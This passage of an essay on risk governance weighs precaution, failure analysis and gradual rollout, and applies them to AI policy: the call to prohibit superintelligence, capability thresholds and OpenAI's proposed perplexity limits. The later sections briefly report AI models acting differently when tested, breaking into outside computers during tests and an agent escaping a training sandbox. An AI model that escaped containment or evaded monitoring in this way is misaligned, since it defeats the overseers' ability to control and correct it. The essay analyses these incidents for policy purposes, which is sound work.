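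The objection is strong against a rule that considers one danger at a time, but few defenders of precaution want such a rule. Sunstein quotes the Wingspread statement without its requirement to examine all the alternatives. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) replies that precaution applies equally to every option, including doing nothing, and that it steers innovation and need not ban anything. A precautionary measure could be a licence, a stricter standard, containment, monitoring or a rule that makes companies pay for damage. Opposition to one technology also helps its competitors. For example, opposition to nuclear power has helped renewable energy.

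Steel has a more exact reply, based on two requirements. *Consistency* means that a version of the principle cannot justify a measure that the same version would also recommend against. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the measures that pass this test. Suppose a government wants to ban nuclear power because it could plausibly cause a catastrophe. If the country would burn coal instead, and coal could plausibly cause a climate catastrophe, the ban fails the consistency test, though requiring stronger containment buildings might pass it.

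These replies answer the charge of paralysis, but they also mean that a supporter of precaution can no longer just point to a danger and demand a ban. Somebody has to trace what each restriction would cause, which is the same kind of work as tracing the effects of a failure.

Steel also argues from history that governments have often delayed too long and have seldom done serious harm by regulating too early. This may partly reflect which harms people can count, since doctors can identify the victims of asbestos but nobody can name the patients whom an abandoned drug would have saved. Boyer (2019), in *Review of the book Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle, D. Steel, 2015*, adds that the historical argument supports only a narrow principle for policies on catastrophic threats to health and the environment. Steel applies his principle more widely, including to preemptive war and to riding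 a motorcycle without a helmet.

Sunstein's position is closer to his opponents' than it appears from the objection. He considers the Rio version sensible, and in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) he supports precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible, partly because politicians may delay without good cause when the costs come now and the benefits much later.

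### How plausible must the catastrophe be?

People can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology. Some fear, for example, that the 5G mobile phone network will seriously damage people's health. If worse harms always required less evidence, people could justify precautions against almost any technology by imagining a severe enough harm.

Hopster's answer is to apply a minimum standard of plausibility first. A fear with no credible scientific basis, such as the one about 5G, fails it however terrible the imagined harm. A worse harm lowers the evidence needed for action only if the fear meets that standard. For example, if there are good grounds to think that reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth could cause a catastrophe, even limited further evidence should be enough to justify stopping it. Steel's favoured version, which Boyer quotes, requires a scientifically plausible mechanism by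 which the activity could lead to catastrophe.

Failure analysis is a good way to find and check such a mechanism. In the imaginary grid, it turns the vague fear that automation might black out the country into a mechanism that any engineer can check, in which six controllers each correct the whole imbalance, so it grows fivefold at every step. A fault tree is useful in the same way, because a critic can say which link is impossible. An analyst who cannot fill in the links has some reason to think the fear is unfounded.

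But a strict demand for a mechanism would rule out some of the cases that first made people want precaution. Stirling points out that with ozone damage and mad cow disease, the mechanisms themselves surprised people, and the problem was not miscalculated probabilities. A regulator who had asked for a plausible mechanism when companies first sold ozone-depleting chemicals would have heard of none.

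He proposes also looking for warning signs, such as whether a chemical travels easily, persists or builds up in living things. For other technologies, the equivalent questions are whether the technology can spread by itself, whether anyone could recall it, and how many essential services would depend on it. A bad answer is a good reason to limit the scale of use or to require a tested way of reversing it, but it does not prove that the technology is dangerous, so it is a poor basis for a permanent ban.

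Precaution can also improve failure analysis. Stirling's list of good practice includes independence from interested parties, a deliberate search for blind spots, attention to people who break the rules, and knowledge from outside the specialist disciplines. A team that followed this list would have been more likely to ask the warfarin clinic's patients about their family doctors, or the Kansas laboratory's staff about washing the animal pens.

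Analysis cannot settle how serious or plausible a threat must be before a government should act. Perez, in *Precautionary Governance and the Limits of Scientific Knowledge*, finds that neither law nor science has an accepted standard for this, and proposes involving the public more widely in the decision. Citizens can fairly claim a say in which risks they bear, but they would still need analysts to tell them what the risks are.

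### One decision, three options

A hypothetical example shows where precaution and failure analysis agree and where they differ. A government can deploy a new technology without a barrier, with a tested barrier, or not at all. A catastrophe would cause a loss of 100,000, in the same units as the gains from the technology. Using the barrier causes a loss of 2 but cuts the risk of catastrophe to a tenth of its level without the barrier.

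| Option | Gain | Risk of catastrophe | Expected loss | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy openly | 10 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 11 | −1 | −99,990 |
| Deploy behind the barrier | 8 | 0.11 in 10,000 | 1.1 | 6.9 | −99,992 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The barrier has the highest expected value. If only the worst case counts, abstaining is the best option and the barrier is the worst, because the government pays for it and still suffers the catastrophe.

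The risk of 1.1 in 10,000 includes the chance that the analysis is mistaken. If the analysts' estimate was one in 100,000 and the government used it without allowing for error, open deployment would be worth 9 and the barrier option 7.9, so the government would decide that the barrier was a waste of money.

Some rules fall between the two extremes. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) argues that policy should give extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring good ones. In one version of her method, the decision-maker squares the probability of the better outcome, which roughly doubles the weight of the catastrophe when the risk is this small. Open deployment is then worth about −12 and the barrier option about 5.8, so the barrier option is still better. Abstaining becomes the better choice only if the catastrophe is weighted at more than about seven times its probability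 (8 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 7.3).

A person may also favour abstaining because they distrust the estimate, even if they give bad outcomes no extra weight. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates these two reasons for pessimism. The barrier option has a negative expected value if the real risk of open deployment is above 8 in 10,000, which is again about seven times the estimate. The Kansas case makes an error of that size easy to believe.

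The result is much less sensitive to whether the barrier works as well as its makers say. If the risk estimate of 1.1 in 10,000 is right, deploying with the barrier is better than abstaining as long as the barrier stops more than 27% of catastrophes. By the rule of three, about 30 trials without a failure support the claim that it stops at least 90%, and about 300 would support 99%, provided the trials resemble real use. A barrier that stops 99% would make deployment worthwhile even if the risk without it were as high as 80 in 10,000. The government may therefore do better to spend money on a stronger barrier than on a more precise estimate of the original risk.

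Sunstein's objection applies to the zero in the last row, which is the most questionable number in the table. Suppose there is a one in 10,000 chance that the technology would have prevented a different catastrophe of the same size. Abstaining then has an expected value of −10, and it no longer has the best worst case.

Cautious rules can also contradict one another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and nobody knows why. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. The death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5. The worst result of adding the chemical is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so under maximin the better choice is to do nothing. *Minimax regret*, another cautious rule,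 compares each result with the best that was possible in hindsight. Adding the chemical can turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, while doing nothing can turn out 7 worse than adding it, so under this rule the better choice is to add it.

### Margins and barriers without probabilities

*There is no core to precaution* argues, against Gardiner, that no single decision rule captures precaution, and offers a few practices from navigation instead. In *Principles of Engineering Safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) sort similar practices from engineering into four groups. Inherently safe design removes the danger, for example by replacing a flammable liquid with one that cannot burn. Safety reserves make a part stronger than it should need to be. Safe-fail design lets a system fail without doing harm, as when a train's brakes engage if they lose air pressure. Procedural safeguards include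 training and inspection.

Möller and Hansson argue that these practices protect against uncertainty as well as known risk, so probabilistic risk assessment cannot replace them. An engineer who makes a beam three times as strong as necessary guards against an unexpected load, a flaw in the steel and a mistake in the calculation, without estimating how likely any of them is.

Toxicologists do something similar when they set a safe dose. They find a level of exposure that is acceptable in animals and usually divide it by 100. If animals tolerate 50 milligrams a day per kilogram of body weight, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams. This protects people even if they are 20 times as sensitive as the animals, but not if they are 500 times as sensitive. The choice of 100 is still a judgement, and a larger factor would rule out more of the substances that are useful.

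Jebari (2015), in *Existential Risks*, extends the idea to unforeseen disasters that could end humanity. He proposes isolated, self-sufficient underground refuges that are permanently occupied. Such a refuge could help some people survive a pandemic, a nuclear war or a disaster that nobody had predicted. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg place this kind of resilience last among their defences. The refuges would not help the billions of people outside them.

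Like precaution, this middle position prepares for failures that the analysts have missed, and like failure analysis, it produces something that people can build and test. But a barrier works only against the kinds of failure that it can physically stop. Load shedding, a sensible general safeguard on the Iberian grid, could not lower the voltage. Engineers need failure analysis to find out which failures a barrier cannot stop and whether it shares a weakness with other barriers.

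Safety margins are also less reliable against a terrorist or a highly capable AI than against the load on a beam, because a terrorist or an AI may look for the weakest point.

### The call to prohibit superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for doing so and a broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work led to modern AI.

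The demand has precedents. Perez describes a 2008 report in which the environmental group Friends of the Earth called for a halt to new sales of food containing nanomaterials (particles engineered at a tiny scale) until there were specific safety laws and the public had a part in the decision. Both campaigns put the burden of proof on the developers, as the Wingspread statement does.

Superintelligence fits the premises of the catastrophe argument better than most technologies do. If people lost control of such a system, they might never regain it. Nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how likely this is. The third premise is disputed. The statement would prohibit only superintelligence, so people would keep the benefits of less capable AI, but they would lose whatever only superintelligence could provide, perhaps including cures for diseases that would otherwise kill millions.

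Critics, including Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, objected that the statement did not define superintelligence and that nobody could turn it into workable policy. A law needs a threshold that officials can measure before a developer crosses it. Critics also asked how anyone could show that such a system is safe without building one. If governments allowed a single official project to build one, that project might acquire dangerous power.

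Present methods could not prove that a large AI model is safe, because analysts cannot list its parts and it may behave differently when it detects a test. A prohibition that lasts until someone demonstrates safety could therefore last a very long time. Supporters can reply that a company should not build a system it cannot show to be safe. That is fair if the danger is as great as they believe, but they should then weigh the benefits lost over decades without the technology. Failure analysts could make the condition less open-ended by specifying in advance what a developer must show, for example that people can still switch the system off when preventing this would serve its objective.

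A prohibition might also fail Steel's consistency test. If only some countries stopped, development might move to less careful developers or to secret projects, and the prohibition could raise the risk of the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. This objection applies much less to an international agreement with inspections of large data centres than to a national ban. Such an agreement could still fail, for example through a hidden data centre or a training method that needs far less computing power, so its designers would have to analyse and test it like any other countermeasure.

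## The case for small steps compared with failure analysis

Like supporters of precaution, supporters of small steps doubt that analysts can foresee the failures that matter. But they argue that a ban mostly stops people from finding out how a technology will go wrong. They would instead introduce it a little at a time and correct what fails.

### Deciding without foresight

The classic defence of small steps is *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), by the political scientist Charles Lindblom. It says that in practice officials compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one, choose one, and repeat the comparison when they see the results. In theory, an official making policy on inflation would list every value at stake, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, and rate every possible policy against all of them. Lindblom argued that this works only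 for very simple problems.

An FMEA of a whole society resembles the method that Lindblom rejected, because both start from a complete list. His alternative, taking small steps, doesn't need a complete list as long as officials can correct what they missed. *Assessing incrementalism* explains that he also argued officials would hear about their mistakes, because every important interest has a watchdog. Officials are less likely to hear about mistakes that involve societal-scale risks. For example, the people who would die in a future pandemic don't know who they are, so they can't lobby anyone.

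David Collingridge applied similar reasoning to technology in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He started from a dilemma, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes as a tension between knowledge and control. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. They learn about the harm only after the technology has become part of the economy and daily life, when changing it is slow and expensive.

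Collingridge favored decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not expect better predictions to solve this problem. A decision is easy to correct if people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and undoing it costs little. In later work he identified features that make a technology hard to correct: large units, long construction times, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. A big nuclear power station has all four. An analyst can check for these features before anything is built, without estimating probabilities.

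In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Aaron Wildavsky, another political scientist, distinguished *anticipation*, which means predicting and preventing dangers, from *resilience*, which means coping with dangers once they appear and recovering from them. He objected to rules that forbid a trial until somebody proves it harmless, because people also learn how to be safer through trials. Anticipation can also waste money. If a government spends $10 million on each of 100 predicted dangers and only five are real, it pays $200 million for each real danger it prevents, and it is no better prepared for a danger nobody predicted.

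Wildavsky still recommended anticipation for dangers that people can predict well and know how to prevent. His preference for resilience is most convincing for dangers that a society can survive, since resilience offers little if nobody is left to recover.

### When trial and error works

Learning by trial and error depends on four conditions:

- the first errors are small;
- they show quickly;
- people can trace them to their cause;
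- people can reverse the step.

The early history of pesticides contains examples of success and failure. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse 1988), a study of American regulation first published in 1986, describes a success that met all four conditions. Beekeepers noticed damage to their bees soon after farmers began to use inorganic pesticides in the 1870s. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed the tree as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s, experts were advising farmers to spray only after the trees had finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly did so.

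Other pesticides violated at least one of them. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate. Arsenic built up in some orchard soils to more than 40 times its natural level, and farmers could not remove it by changing to another spray. People could also blame the wrong cause. In 1925, newspapers wrongly attributed an epidemic in New Jersey and Philadelphia to pesticide residues on fruit. By luck, the false alarm led federal inspectors to discover apples with very high residues.

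A mistake in a small trial can still do great harm. An experiment may use only one flask of virus, but if the virus infects a laboratory worker and can spread between people, it may cause a pandemic.

### How delay turns a small step into a large one

If the use of a product doubles every year and its harm takes five years to appear, use will be 2⁵ = 32 times larger when the first victims fall ill than when they were exposed.

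Suppose that 1,000 people use the product in its first year, that nobody uses it in more than one year, and that it harms one in every 1,000 users. By the end of the year in which the first victim falls ill, 63,000 people have used the product and it has harmed 63 of them, but doctors have seen only one of those victims.

A single case may not be enough for doctors to recognise a pattern. If they need about 15 cases, they must wait another three years, because one case appears in the first year of illness, two in the next, then four and eight. Use is then 2⁸ = 256 times its original level. In general, if people take *L* years to recognise a harm and use doubles every *D* years, use grows in the meantime by a factor of

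2^(*L* ÷ *D*)

People can reduce this factor by slowing growth or by finding the harm sooner. With a five-year delay, growth of about 15% a year would limit it to 2. A laboratory test that revealed the same harm within one year would also limit it to 2, even if use kept doubling every year. Testing can replace much of the waiting, but only for harms that somebody has thought to test for.

### Five American cases, forty years later

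Morone and Woodhouse asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States despite several close calls. They expected to find poor regulation but found "a surprisingly intelligent process". Regulators protected against the worst outcomes, erred on the side of caution, tested in advance, set priorities and learned from experience, though they did not use all these strategies in every case or always use them well.

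The five cases have aged very differently:

| Case | Main approach that the book describes | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemicals | Learn from errors, then test new chemicals before sale and set priorities | Another group of persistent chemicals, PFAS, spread into the blood of nearly all Americans before regulators limited it in drinking water |
| Nuclear reactors | Limit the damage from a concentrated accident | Major accidents happened at Chernobyl and Fukushima, but none of that size in the United States |
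| Recombinant DNA (genes moved between organisms) | Set safety rules for experiments | The technique became routine, but experiments that make viruses more dangerous revived the dispute |
| Ozone layer | Use scientists to detect the threat early | Countries agreed in 1987 to restrict the main chemicals, and the layer is slowly recovering |
| Greenhouse effect | Use scientists to detect the threat early | Carbon dioxide in the air rose from about 347 parts per million in 1986 to over 420, and the warming is already doing harm |

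Of the cases Morone and Woodhouse studied, recombinant DNA came closest to showing the complete system in operation. In the mid-1970s, people feared that altered bacteria would escape and cause an epidemic. Scientists and officials began with strict rules and relaxed them as thousands of experiments caused no known illness. They still learned by small steps, but they deliberately made the first steps very cautious, and experience later showed that less caution would have been enough.

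The ozone case involved both foresight and experience. In 1974, scientists warned that chemicals in aerosol sprays might damage the ozone layer, long before anybody could have counted the resulting skin cancers. But they did not predict the hole over Antarctica, which other scientists measured and reported in 1985. The remedy is slow because the chemicals stay in the atmosphere for decades. United Nations scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

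Climate change is the clearest failure. Morone and Woodhouse were too optimistic in expecting no harm for at least half a century, but they already doubted that governments could avert global risks that involve central parts of people's way of life. The warning came early enough for governments to act. Lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle, so more trial and error would not have helped much.

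Morone and Woodhouse studied only the United States, which makes the overall record look better than it was. Lowrance pointed out in a review, *And Grappling With Its Risks*, that their book appeared in the same year as the Chernobyl disaster and the loss of Challenger. Two years earlier, a leak at an American company's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed several thousand people. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that the United States might simply have been lucky. Their cases are good evidence that regulators can combine caution, testing and learning, but much weaker evidence that the combination is enough.

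### Releasing AI gradually

*Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) argues that a gradual transition to very capable AI is better than a sudden one, because people and institutions can adapt and developers can learn from real use while the stakes are still fairly low.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a broader version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Like Wildavsky, they would rely mainly on resilience. If they are right about the speed, many errors will appear while AI still controls relatively little.

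In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied that AI could speed up AI research and that many professionals already use chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganise. The main question is therefore whether the dangerous steps depend on slow organisations or can happen inside the companies that build AI.

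The breaches of 2026 support the critics on this point. Models broke into outside computers during tests, so slow adoption by customers would not have prevented the damage. A developer that releases models to the public gradually may still take large steps in its training and testing.

How well AI meets the four conditions depends on how it is used. If a customer-service chatbot quotes a wrong fare, the error is small, the customer will probably complain soon, and the airline can switch the chatbot off. But if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy them and the company can't take them back. Causes can also be hard to trace. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause for its models' behaviour in the breaches.

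A developer can also stop before release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. At that stage, OpenAI could correct the error by calling off the launch, without recalling anything. This is good evidence that test results can stop a release, but OpenAI set the standard and judged the result itself.

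### Capability thresholds

Companies set capability thresholds to try to decide in advance which steps will need new safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers specify capabilities that would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training create and use biological weapons.

This works only if the company can tell when it has reached the threshold. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, warned that tests of AI capabilities were not on track to do what such commitments require of them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains that developers justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some upper limit. If a model passes every available test, its score no longer shows how much more it can do.

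Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), he later proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. The delay would give people time to find errors before the model helped build its successor, but it would not help with errors that take longer than the waiting period to appear.

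In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that when Amodei made his case, his company was winning the AI race. Lindblom's watchdogs would need enough access to contradict the companies.

### A shared limit on prediction scores

In November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* still calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports their two principles, that the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer must show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit.

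This resembles the path biologists took with recombinant DNA. Altman and Brockman did not specify where to set the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They argue that companies must share the same rules so that careful ones do not fall behind. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and it said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

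Their suggested metric is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, also called *pretraining loss*. A lower loss means better predictions.

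OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as saying that he does not know what those capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. A small reduction in loss could therefore greatly increase the danger.

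Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the effort but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. (This is Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, not the Kaplan who defined risk with Garrick.) The biggest drawback is that loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards to solve problems and carry out tasks. Faisal gives the figures that Kaplan used for four OpenAI models:

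| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to show only the least a model can do. This is a serious objection, because a safety limit needs an upper bound on capability.

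The second drawback is that a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make models depart from human intentions. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports Anthropic's evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) adds that companies could use the time under the limit to find better training methods. The next step might be larger when the limit loosened.

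Comparing companies is also difficult. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.65, so a limit at 0.70 would stop only the second. Davidmanheim warns that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but the companies would also have to use the same text.

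Kaplan's objections are strong against a limit based on loss alone, but Pachocki proposed "perplexity and other measurements". Loss has also remained informative while many other tests have become too easy. Kaplan would combine loss with a measure of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

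Another option is to limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition meant to work even if companies relabel their projects to avoid it. They analysed how the rule could fail and, to guard against the more dangerous error, prefer to count an activity when it is unclear whether it improves capabilities.

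### Where foresight helps and where experience does

If the imaginary country with six regional grids had added one controller after its trial instead of five, the two controllers would have overcorrected together, and even small imbalances would have swung back and forth without dying down. Operators could have seen this within minutes and stopped. They would not have needed to list the failure beforehand, because ordinary operation would have revealed it while the damage was still small.

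The shared timekeeping module is a different kind of danger. It made a regional blackout likely about once in 200 years. If the country adds one region a year for six years, it gains 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 years of regional experience. The chance of seeing such a blackout in that time is only about 10%, so the rollout would probably look like a success. An engineer who compared the parts lists of the three safeguards could find the module before the first region switched over.

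Failure analysis can also show which steps would be hard to reverse. A hospital that buys an AI system can fairly easily reverse the decision while its staff can still do the work themselves. Once they have left, cancelling the contract does not restore the old service. The hospital could therefore test every year how well it copes with the system switched off, and postpone further staff cuts if the results get worse.

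Experience is most valuable for revealing failures that nobody listed, such as the omitted doses in the antibiotics experiment, but somebody has to look for those failures. Anthropic learned nothing from its first three breaches until OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its own records.
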